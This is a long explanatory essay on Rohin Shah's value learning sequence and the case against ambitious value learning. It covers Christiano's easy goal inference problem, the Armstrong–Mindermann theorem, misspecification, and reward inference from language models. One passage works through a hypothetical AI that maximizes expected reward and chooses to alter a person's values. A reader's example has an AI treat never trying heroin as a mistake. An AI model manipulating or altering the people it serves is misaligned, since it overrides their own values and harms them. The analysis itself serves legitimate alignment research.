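# Rohin Shah's value learning sequence and the case against ambitious value learning

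## What ambitious value learning is and why it needs a model of human mistakes

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system infers what people want from evidence about them, so programmers don't have to write it all down. Rohin Shah published a sequence of posts about it between autumn 2018 and February 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers who study how to make advanced AI do what people intend. Shah was then a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and had come to the subject from program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, according to the introduction to Shah's talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*. The forum was new, and Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, describes the sequence as one of three that would supply it with a daily post in its first weeks.

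The contents page, *Value Learning*, lists eighteen posts in three parts. Part one is about whether an AI could learn from human behavior a rule for scoring outcomes that would be safe to maximize, a project Shah calls ambitious value learning. Part two is about whether an AI needs such a rule at all. Part three covers narrow value learning, in which a system learns to behave as people want within a limited domain. Shah wrote nearly all of the two later parts, but the first is mostly other people's work. He wrote its opening and closing posts, and the essays between them are by other AI researchers, with one by Paul Christiano, one by Stuart Armstrong, one by Jacob Steinhardt and one by Steinhardt with Owain Evans. Christiano's essay is older than the sequence and belongs to his blog on AI control. Arbital's copy of it, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, also places it there.

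In part one, Shah presents ambitious value learning as difficult but does not claim to show that it is impossible. At the outset he wrote that the most obvious form of the project faces serious and "potentially insurmountable" conceptual obstacles, but that a different formulation, or assumptions built into the AI by hand, might get around them. In a comment under his opening post, *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), he said he would argue that the project is "difficult and probably not what we should be aiming for", then corrected himself to say that the posts he had collected argue for that claim or for weaker versions of it. At the end of the sequence he still saw possible ways to rescue the idea, though they looked quite difficult to him.

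Ambitious value learning mattered because many people in the field had assumed it was the main approach. When a Cambridge reading group discussed part one of the sequence in February 2019, *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019) introduced the idea as the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety, and as almost the only solution for anyone who thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals.

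### The specification problem and inverse reinforcement learning

Shah presents ambitious value learning as a proposed solution to the specification problem, the problem of defining the behavior we want from an AI system. Computing that behavior is a separate problem, so a specification that defines the right behavior in principle succeeds even if it is completely impractical to compute.

Shah assumes that the AI contains an explicit utility function U, which gives a score U(h) to each whole history h of the world, and that it acts to maximize the expected score. (A reward function, which scores each action in each state, would work just as well here if the scores may depend on the past.) He makes this assumption "by fiat" and only mentions the usual grounds for it. One is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that an agent whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts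 as if it were maximizing expected utility. Another is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to collect as much reward as they can.

On this picture, the specification problem is to find the right U. Suppose Anna sets her alarm for six so that she can run before work, but on most mornings she turns it off and sleeps until seven. A programmer building her a helpful assistant might give it one point for every run. A capable system would then get Anna out of bed to run even when she had a fever or a funeral to attend that morning. Shah doubts that anyone will get U right just by thinking hard, because small errors can lead to bad results and real systems have satisfied the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so perhaps it could find U.

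The nearest existing technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, while IRL looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Given a record of Anna's mornings, IRL would estimate how much she cares about sleep and about running. Much IRL research aims only at imitation, where the best possible result is to match the person. Ambitious value learning, as Shah defines it, aims to use human behavior to learn a utility function that captures what people care about, so that an AI far more capable than they are could maximize it and make them better off than they could make themselves.

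### What Shah grants

Shah then makes the task as easy as he can by allowing unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behavior, including data that no one could collect. Researchers may place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with false memories of the life that led there, and observe them. They could rerun the same Tuesday morning a million times, or give Anna a false memory of training for a marathon and see whether she gets up. Shah added the sentence about false memories because Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, asked in the comments what "data" included and warned that the answer would surprise people.

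These assumptions set aside several problems that would be serious in practice. The AI never acts on a utility function it is still learning, never meets a situation so unlike its training data that the learned function stops making sense, and never gets stuck on a poor function while searching for the best one. An objection that still holds under these assumptions is strong, because faster chips, larger datasets and better training methods would not remove it. But behavior is the only kind of evidence Shah assumes is unlimited, so the argument would not apply to a method that also examined the workings of Anna's brain. Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), the post that closes part one, lists that method among the ways forward.

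### The easy goal inference problem

In his essay, Christiano describes the approach as observing what a user says and does, inferring the user's preferences, and then trying to make the world better by those preferences. He considers this a particularly promising angle on AI safety, partly because researchers can start building such systems now. But he thinks it rests on the optimistic assumption that one can model a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values that agent is imperfectly pursuing.

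To isolate the assumption, Christiano supposes that we have unlimited computation and a person's complete policy, a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is then to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Shah treats this as ambitious value learning under the same generous assumptions. Christiano calls the problem wide open and thinks it would remain very hard even for a simplified person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

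For Anna, the table has an entry for six o'clock on every possible morning, and most of those entries are "turns off the alarm". An AI with the table can predict her perfectly. But if it uses the table to choose its own actions, it will only imitate her, and so it will usually turn off the alarm too.

Suppose the AI then infers a utility function by assuming that Anna always does what is best by her own values. It looks for a function U that gives her policy, π, the highest expected score of any policy open to her. Many functions meet this condition, and all of them rate sleeping until seven at least as highly as running. Since no policy open to Anna beats π, an AI in her position cannot score higher than she does. As Shah summarizes it, such a system recovers human behavior and does not surpass it. An AI with abilities that Anna lacks could score higher on U, but it would also carry out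 her mistakes more effectively, for instance by silencing the alarm before it wakes her.

To do better than Anna in a sense she would welcome, the AI has to decide which of her actions were mistakes. If she wants to run, turning off the alarm is a mistake, and a good assistant helps her get up. If she wants to sleep, the mistake is setting the alarm the night before to satisfy an idea of herself that she does not really share, and a good assistant leaves the alarm off. To choose between these interpretations, the AI needs a mistake model, an account of how a person's actions depart from what would best serve their values. The model determines which parts of her policy the AI keeps and which it discards, which is why Christiano says "it's the main affair".

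In machine learning, we normally choose between two models by testing which predicts better. That test cannot decide between the two stories about Anna, because once their details are filled in, both predict that on every morning, real or simulated, she sets the alarm and turns it off. The table is already complete, so there is nothing further to observe. Asking her does not help either, because her answers are also behavior and already in the table. In the evening she says she wants to run, and at six she says she wants to be left alone. To decide which statement to believe, we again need to know which one is a mistake. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved a formal version of this step.

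The remaining option is to write the mistake model by hand, and Christiano's case against this rests more on judgment than on logic. The models that IRL researchers were using were very simple. Some added random noise to the system's observations of the person, and others assumed that people choose randomly but favor better options. Neither fits Anna, who fails in the same way at the same hour. Christiano writes that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution, not from a rational agent with some noise added. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimizing would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hoped to learn. He doubts that describing human imperfections is any easier than describing human behavior completely.

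He allows that a crude model of human errors is good enough in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but he expects it to fail for designing a city or running a company. He thinks progress in cognitive science might produce an answer for the general case, but is more likely to show that the question was not well defined. His claim that accuracy alone cannot separate values from mistakes is hard to dispute, but his claim that no one will write down a good enough model of mistakes is an informed guess. A further question is how wrong a model can be before it does harm.

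A commenter on the essay suggested that when someone's preference is unclear, the AI could avoid the verdict by protecting that person's ability to choose and accepting a somewhat worse result. For Anna, this would mean leaving her in control of the alarm. The rule is sensible, but in every unclear case, an AI following it would give up the aim of doing better than she does.

### Why not settle for imitation?

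The argument so far applies only to systems meant to outperform people, since a system that only had to imitate them perfectly would not need a model of their mistakes. There is also a safety case for stopping at imitation, since *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter) argues that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction.

Shah answers in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that if safe methods do not exceed human performance, people will probably turn to unsafe methods that do, because they have an economic incentive to. Anna has little reason to pay for an assistant that turns off her alarm just as she would. Christiano similarly argues that many important uses of AI require better decisions than the available experts can make, and that control is hardest in those uses.

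This premise is about markets and institutions, and Shah gives it one sentence in parentheses. It is plausible, but someone who accepts all of Christiano's reasoning could still reject this premise, and with it the conclusion. Imitations of skilled people could be cheap, fast and numerous, and might satisfy much of the demand. Rules or agreements might restrain the rest. The case against ambitious value learning does not depend on whether this happens, since imitation would be a way to do without it.

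### Wei Dai's objection and Shah's reply

Dai's question about false memories led to a deeper objection, that the simulated worlds would change the people inside them. Someone with different life experiences ends up "a different person with different values", so watching one person across many invented lives cannot yield a single complete and consistent utility function. Anna may love running if she remembers a marathon but hate it if she remembers ruining her knee. Neither version of her has made a mistake, and it is unclear which one the AI should learn from.

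Shah said he did not plan to address this in the sequence. He suggested keeping the person's real memories and starting the invented experiences from the present. But he granted that if different experiences lead to different values, then the search for a true human utility function "is doomed", along with any other framework in which an AI maximizes expected utility. Later in the thread he accepted that the problem remains even with a fixed starting point. A person who hears one convincing moral argument and never hears a second may settle on different life goals than if she had heard only the second.

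Dai was the more hopeful of the two at this point, and proposed learning in two stages. The AI would first find out how people want their lives to go while they are still working out their values. They might ask for a safe place to think, other people to talk to, and help from the AI without pressure. The AI would then work out which future lives fit that description and learn the full utility function from those lives alone. In Anna's case, it would ignore what she does at six in the morning, ask how she would like to decide whether running matters to her, arrange that, and learn from her after she has decided.

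Shah replied that this proposal also contains a mistake model. It assumes that anything people do might be mistaken, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most of its kind and said it could work, but it could also be false. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, when they might have been better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. Dai found Shah's description a bit of a stretch. He said he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his life to go, and that he wanted protection from an AI's arguments only because he had no safe way to hear them.

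Shah agreed. He wrote that the mistake model in Dai's proposal is incorrect and that the AI would not infer the true utility function, but that it might infer one "sufficiently close that we get a great future". This is a significant concession, because if a false mistake model can still lead to a great future, showing that a proposal contains one does not refute it. Almost any scheme for learning values can be redescribed as an assumption about mistakes. Shah recommended doing this to pinpoint what a proposal relies on, though he granted that other ways of thinking about the problem are useful too. The remaining objection depends on how wrong the assumption is and how much harm an AI would do by maximizing the utility function it infers.

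## Why behavior does not determine both values and mistakes

Machine learning researchers usually learn the missing part of a model from data. An AI might therefore infer Anna's values and mistakes together, by searching for the combination that best explains her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails unless the AI starts with assumptions that it can't learn from any amount of behavior. Shah's sequence relies on this result.

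### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. The reward function R takes values between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. If Anna's values changed overnight, her planner would determine how her behavior changed. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The AI is given the complete policy π and has to find the right compatible pair, keep R and discard p.

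Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose someone proposes that Anna values only visits to the dentist. This account of Anna is absurd, but it predicts all her actions if we pair that reward function with a planner that sets the alarm at night and turns it off at six no matter what she values.

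Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. First, doubling every reward leaves the best behavior unchanged, so this ambiguity is harmless. Second, an agent's behavior in a single environment may reveal too little about its rewards, but if the agent is perfectly rational, watching it in enough other environments solves that. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains no matter how much behavior we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann see it as a case of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

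### The regret bound

An AI that cannot identify R might still look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every candidate for R. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a bound that limits how well such a policy can do in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to people by treating a person's behavior as a corrupted version of the behavior that would serve them best.

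The regret of a policy ρ under a reward function R is the total reward that the best policy would earn minus what ρ earns. For any policy ρ the AI might follow,

max over R of Reg(ρ, R) ≥ ½ · max over ρ′ and R of Reg(ρ′, R).

The proof uses the reward function R with the largest gap between the total reward of the best policy, M, and that of the worst, m. If the AI's policy earns v under R, its regret is M − v. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the best possible total −m and the AI's total −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one is at least half of that. For example, with M = 10, m = −10 and v = 4, the regrets are 6 and 14. By Theorem 1, the person's behavior is compatible with both R and its reverse, so the AI cannot rule out the one that gives the larger regret.

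This is a worst-case bound, and it leaves open how likely the worst case is. Everitt and colleagues called their own version unsurprising because it allows every conceivable corruption of the signal. Nobody believes that Anna values going to the dentist above everything else, and the bound matters only if an AI has no principled reason to give such hypotheses less weight.

### An agent with three buttons

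Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, which Shah reposted in the sequence, gives a small example. An agent H can press button B(0) or button B(1), and an outside observer can press button X. H presses B(0) until the observer presses X, then B(1) until the observer presses X again, and so on. The example has two states, depending on whether X has been pressed an even or an odd number of times, and two actions in each state. Every row of the following table reproduces H's behavior exactly.

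| Reading of H | Reward for B(0) and B(1), X even | Reward for B(0) and B(1), X odd | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No values | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Presses B(0) when X is even and B(1) when X is odd, whatever the rewards |
| X overrides a fixed wish for B(0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Takes the highest reward when X is even; presses B(1) when X is odd, whatever the rewards |
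| X frees H to follow a fixed wish for B(1) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | Presses B(0) when X is even, whatever the rewards; takes the highest reward when X is odd |

Armstrong gives human equivalents for these readings of H's behavior. Pressing X might switch which button gives H pleasure, subject H to coercive brain surgery, or release H from tiresome social obligations. A helpful AI would leave H alone if H is rational, keep people away from X if X is surgery, and press X once if X is a release. If it took H to be anti-rational, it would try to make H do the opposite of what H does now.

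One commenter compared H to a retractable pen and suggested that the concept of values does not apply to it. Armstrong replied that many human values, the ones people have not examined much, are like H and its buttons, swayed by considerations that may or may not be relevant.

The override reading becomes more troubling when the AI can press X. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that is almost sure a person has a fixed wish, but gives a small probability to the hypothesis that whatever the person pursues after being altered is what they truly value. Suppose the original wish is worth at most 10 to the person, and the AI could install a new one that is easy to satisfy, is worth 100, and would still earn 9.9 by the standard of the old wish. If the AI gives the second hypothesis a probability of 1%, altering the person has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.9, or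 about 10.8, while leaving them alone has a value of at most 10. A system that maximizes expected reward would therefore alter the person, so uncertainty about R does not by itself make the AI cautious.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face endless theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones. The most general formal version of this rule uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly require a program about as long as the list itself. An AI could give more weight to planner–reward pairs with lower complexity and hope that the sensible pair ranks highest.

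This does get rid of the dentist, because a reward function that doesn't affect the behavior only lengthens the description. But the theory that replaces it is no better. Given any compatible pair (p, R), a short program can compute π by applying p to R, and another can turn π into the pair "follow π whatever the rewards, and all rewards are zero". The description of this second pair is therefore at most some constant c longer than that of the first. Since this holds even when the first pair is the simplest compatible one, the zero-reward pair is always within c of the minimum length.

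The same argument covers two more pairs. In one, the reward function gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always takes the highest immediate reward. The other reverses both signs, so the reward function gives −1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always takes the lowest immediate reward. The paper calls all three pairs degenerate. They reproduce the policy exactly but contain no information about what the person wants beyond what the person does.

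Simplicity is also a poor way to tell a sensible reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as if its signs were reversed. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The pair (−p, −R) describes someone who wants the reverse of everything Anna wants but fails so consistently that she acts exactly as Anna does. Its description needs only two extra minus signs, yet an AI that maximized −R would do as badly as possible by Anna's actual values.

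In physics, it does no harm when two theories make the same predictions. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. We could use the angel theory for every calculation and get the same results. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behavior, as the two stories about Anna's alarm do, yet lead to very different futures once an AI maximizes those preferences. In a comment on the essay, a reader gives the more alarming example of an AI that treats it as a mistake that a person has never tried heroin.

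### What is proved and what is argued

The simplicity results are proven, but they depend on the language in which the programs are written. For example, a language could encode the sensible pair as the single digit 0 and make the description of every other pair very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the simple operations above add at most c to a description's length. They acknowledge that which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question.

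The size of c also matters. Under the standard weighting, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference means odds of about a thousand to one. Two pairs of "comparable" complexity can therefore have very different probabilities. The proofs remove the reason to trust simplicity, but they do not establish which pair it favors, so it could still pick the right one.

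The paper offers only a conjecture for that stronger claim, Conjecture 9, which states that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It describes its arguments for the conjecture as mostly qualitative. One is that a sensible pair has to contain detailed information about bias, while the degenerate pairs contain none. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper also argues that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so any particular decomposition of behavior into values and mistakes also encodes facts about whoever made it. Nobody has found a simple recipe for separating the two, although people have studied human rationality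 for thousands of years.

The argument from bias is weaker than it first appears. Anna's policy is itself very complex. If her brain runs something like the sensible planner on something like the sensible reward function, the shortest program for her policy may already contain both, in which case specifying the sensible pair would take almost no extra code. The argument from varying judgments is better, because it concerns information that is not in the policy.

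The submitted version of the paper assumed that describing a person's biases takes a good deal of information even when the policy is already known, and it used this assumption in a theorem. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought that one of its constants had been chosen to make the proof work. The authors' response did not prove the assumption, but the reviewer found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score, while still seeing little that was new in the regret bound.

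Shah cautioned when he reposted Armstrong's essay that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and he considered it only suggestive about regularization, the penalties on complicated models that machine learning uses in practice. An appendix to the paper partly extends the result. The zero-reward pair remains near the minimum if the measure also counts running time, and the other two degenerate pairs do so if the planner can read the reward function's code. Penalizing only the planner or only the reward function fails too, since each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs, but not a combination that uses the zero-reward pair in half of all states and another degenerate pair in the rest.

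### Objections and normative assumptions

People infer one another's goals from behavior all the time and often agree about them, which seems to conflict with the result. But the theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not get from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. For example, Anna's friends assume that she does not secretly want the reverse of everything she pursues, and they could not have learned this by observing her.

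This reply turns the objection into a research program, since people already make the missing assumptions and someone might write them down. It is less clear how widely those assumptions apply. One reader of the repost said that people can usually predict one another's values, but another answered that this works only between people who are already similar. A far more capable AI maximizing an inferred reward function could change the world until few situations resembled the ones in which human judgments agree.

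Another objection is that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to separate values from mistakes. In the same thread, a commenter wrote that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The anti-rational and sign-reversed readings imply that he wanted to stab himself, and the zero-reward reading implies that he did not care. He thought this was reason enough to discard all three, and he expected similar test cases to rule out most of the harmful readings.

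Armstrong agreed that excluding any particular reward function is easy. But there are a vast number of them, many simpler than the right one, and he thought that adding examples until only the right one remained would amount to "hand-crafting" it. When asked to be explicit, the commenter proposed scoring each pair of planner and reward function on whether the pair predicts which actions people take and avoid, whether the reward function itself favors the actions they take, and how simple the planner and the reward function each are. He gave the most weight to accurate prediction and a simple reward function.

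The zero-reward pair fully satisfies the two more heavily weighted criteria. The choice of reward function then depends on how much weight the other two criteria get, and no behavior determines that. The commenter was right that small assumptions exclude a great deal, but the proposal illustrates Armstrong's point that what remains is not obviously safe to maximize. Armstrong told the commenter that he still wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work and was looking for assumptions that would get around his own result.

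Another participant in the thread raised a different difficulty, that an assumption can be strong enough to select a reward function and still select the wrong one. Suppose the AI assumes that people's actions serve their goals better than random actions would. If humanity is unknowingly making a terrible future more likely, the AI might infer that people prefer that future.

A third objection is that the theorem concerns only outward behavior, and researchers could examine the process that produces it. The paper's example is a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet when she could fold. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm her opponent, Bob, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose to him. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Examining her algorithm could show whether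 she relies on the cards or on Bob's manner. But this works only if researchers know which variable is her estimate from the cards, and neurons are not labelled with what they represent.

Armstrong develops the reply in *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. We may know only its behavior, its algorithm as well, or also which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, preferences and action selection. He thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm from the behavior, but not for inferring the labels from the algorithm. We can always label a part that just passes signals along "preferences" and everything else "action selection", which is the zero-reward pair again. The three-button agent is another example, because the description of H is its complete algorithm and all five readings remain possible.

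Knowing the algorithm still allows a wider range of normative assumptions. Armstrong suggests requiring, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. A few such requirements might be enough to identify human preferences, or the parts of the mind might be too entangled for even many examples to separate them. He regards this as an open empirical question, so the objection weakens the theorem's practical force more than the other two do.

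### Inferring the rewards of language models

The theorem is not specific to humans, and researchers now infer reward functions from the outputs of language models. These models make good test cases because developers often train them with a known reward function, so researchers can check the inferred function against it. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used models trained to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They compared each model's outputs before and after this training and calculated a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the difference.

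A reward function can explain behavior well and still be bad to maximize. Many reward functions fitted the behavior of the trained models. On a model with about a billion parameters, inference in five successive rounds narrowed the distribution over reward functions far more than inference in a single round, and the logarithm of its spread fell from −196 to −897. Yet the two versions were almost equally good at distinguishing the trained model's outputs from the untrained model's, at about 75% and 76%. When the researchers trained new models on the inferred rewards, the reward from the first round produced a model that avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", while rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward.

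Bou and colleagues fixed the planner in advance, however, so the ambiguity they reduced is not the one in Theorem 1. In their model, the probability of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of α times the difference in reward, where α is a positive constant. If we reverse the signs of both α and the reward function, every probability stays the same. Their starting distribution is symmetric around zero, so if the sign of α were unknown, the data would leave the true reward function and its opposite equally likely. Choosing a positive α is a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one.

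Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compared trained models with their untrained versions, and reconstructed rewards that correlated at least 0.89 with the true ones. Models trained on the reconstructed rewards were nearly indistinguishable in quality from the originals. The researchers acknowledge that several reward functions can produce the same policy and do not claim to recover the exact one. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each output by an exponential function of its reward. This is the ideal result of the standard training method, which rewards good outputs and penalizes drift from the original model, so the assumed planner is close to the real one. Engineers can work out a language model's planner from its training procedure, but they have no comparable record for Anna's.

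## What happens when the assumed model of human mistakes is wrong

If behavior cannot reveal both a person's values and their mistakes, researchers could write a model of the mistakes by hand and infer only the values. Shah raises this option in a note above the next essay in the sequence. He grants that such a model would be incomplete and inaccurate, but it would do better than assuming that people never err, and researchers could improve it whenever they noticed it failing. Steinhardt warns in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a wrong model can predict the available data well and still be wrong about what its builders wanted to know.

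Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, and misspecified if no setting does. A misspecified model therefore has no true parameters. With a well-specified model and enough data, the parameters that predict best are the true ones, under some technical conditions.

His illustration is a straight line fitted to points on a curve. Suppose the curve is y = x² and all the data lie between x = 0 and x = 1. The best line has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than about 0.17 in that range. At x = 10, however, it gives a little under 10, while the true value is 100. Data from between x = 2 and x = 3 would have given a slope of 5. Another million points between 0 and 1 would only make us more certain of the wrong slope, whereas more data does fix overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise because it has too little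 data.

Shah's assumption of unlimited data provides points from the whole curve, but a person's values are not on the curve. Steinhardt's example is a model that infers how much people like various drinks from what they buy, without any record of the weather. People buy cold drinks on hot days, so the model may attribute those purchases to something else that varies with temperature. Or it may infer smaller differences in how much people like the drinks and attribute the purchases to chance. Either way, its sales forecasts could be good, but its utility estimates would be wrong.

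### Alice's deadline

Steinhardt and Evans apply the warning to inverse reinforcement learning with the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work or wait. Working gives her an immediate reward of -1 and a later reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day she waits. The AI knows the immediate reward and has to infer R. Alice waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

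They ran the inference with two models. One makes the usual assumption in IRL, that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise of unknown strength. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to discount the near future so steeply that preferences reverse as a reward approaches. To see how this causes procrastination, suppose that R is 2.5, that it arrives the day after she works, and that Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow looks slightly better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so she waits and expects to work the next day. She makes the same comparison every morning until the ninth, when she can no longer postpone the work and does it because 0.25 is better than nothing.

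The near-optimal model doesn't allow for this. A fully rational Alice would do the work on day 1 or never, because delay only reduces the reward, so the model treats her waiting on day 1 as evidence that R is small. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean the paper isn't worth writing. Then she writes it on day 9. An optimal agent without noise wouldn't do this, so the model attributes the whole sequence to strong noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it started. After nine days, the AI has learned almost nothing about how much Alice cares, and in the meantime it might have helped her abandon the paper. The model that allows for discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care. The two models would differ more with a longer deadline.

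A good model of human mistakes clearly helps here, but Steinhardt and Evans built the right bias into the model themselves. They also list errors that have nothing to do with irrationality. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an AI that assumes they knew the opening hours would infer that they wanted a walk.

Long plans make inference more sensitive to modeling errors. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions, while a model that has the goal right but contains some other small error may predict fewer correctly.

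### Learning the mistakes of simulated people

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's mistakes from data, making just enough assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Both versions of their method assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also assumes that researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks. The AI uses those tasks to learn a planner, which is a model of how the person plans, and then uses the planner to infer the rewards in the other tasks. The second version instead assumes that the person is close to optimal. The AI first trains the planner to imitate a perfect one, then adjusts the planner and rewards together until they fit the person's behavior.

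The planner was a neural network whose layers mimic value iteration, an algorithm that works out how good each position is by repeatedly looking one step ahead. Because the network is differentiable, the AI can calculate how a small change to any reward or internal weight would change the predicted behavior, and use this to improve its guesses about the rewards and weights in many small steps.

Simulated agents stood in for people on random 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly, one was shortsighted, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. The other two were hyperbolic discounters, only one of which foresaw its own temptations. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The AI saw 8,000 examples of behavior, and in the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these included the rewards. The researchers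 then gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned. The table averages the results over the six agents in each group.

| Method | Noise-free agents | Noisy agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to assume noisily optimal choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
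| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact value iteration in place of the network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

When the AI assumed only that each agent planned consistently, it inferred nearly useless rewards and earned almost nothing, as we would expect from the theorem. But it predicted the noise-free agents' moves on new grids better than any other method. For the agent that planned perfectly, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal.

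Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from using a network that plans only approximately. With exact value iteration, the score for the perfectly planning agent was 98%, compared with 87% and 88.5% for the two learned planners. Their conclusion fits the noise-free agents better than the noisy ones, for which exact value iteration did far worse than either learned planner. They recommended a middle course that combines learning from data with what is already known about human biases.

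Shah was less enthusiastic about the work when Daniel Filan interviewed him in December 2020. He said the extra assumptions had helped only a little, and that he had expected known rewards to help much more. He also said the assumption of consistent planning had no precise meaning. In practice it meant using a single neural network and relying on such networks' tendency to find simple functions. The scoring was also fairly forgiving, since it depended mainly on identifying the square with the highest reward. He was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence, and fairly confident that learning a reward function from behavior alone and then optimizing it perfectly would not work.

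Others have continued in this direction. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, drops the separate planner and trains a model to infer rewards directly from behavior, however suboptimal that behavior is.

### How much error can inference tolerate?

Nobody expects a perfect model of human mistakes, so a lot depends on how errors in the model affect the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward function, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward function. The calculation may not reveal that the model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of behavior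 still implies a well-defined reward function, but that function need not be the agent's own.

The most pessimistic theorems are in a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. A mistake model is robust to a given error if an AI that uses the model is guaranteed to infer a reward function within some chosen distance of the true one.

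One theorem shows that no model in which behavior changes continuously with rewards, including the standard models of noisy choice, is robust to small changes in the observed behavior. Even a tiny change removes any guarantee that the inferred reward function is within a given distance below 1 of the true one. For example, suppose one person barely cares about anything, so their reward function is close to zero, and a second person has the opposite reward function. Both behave almost at random, so their policies are almost identical, and a tiny error can make the AI mistake one for the other. Ruling out small reward functions doesn't help, because we can make any reward function large by adding rewards that cancel out and leave behavior unchanged.

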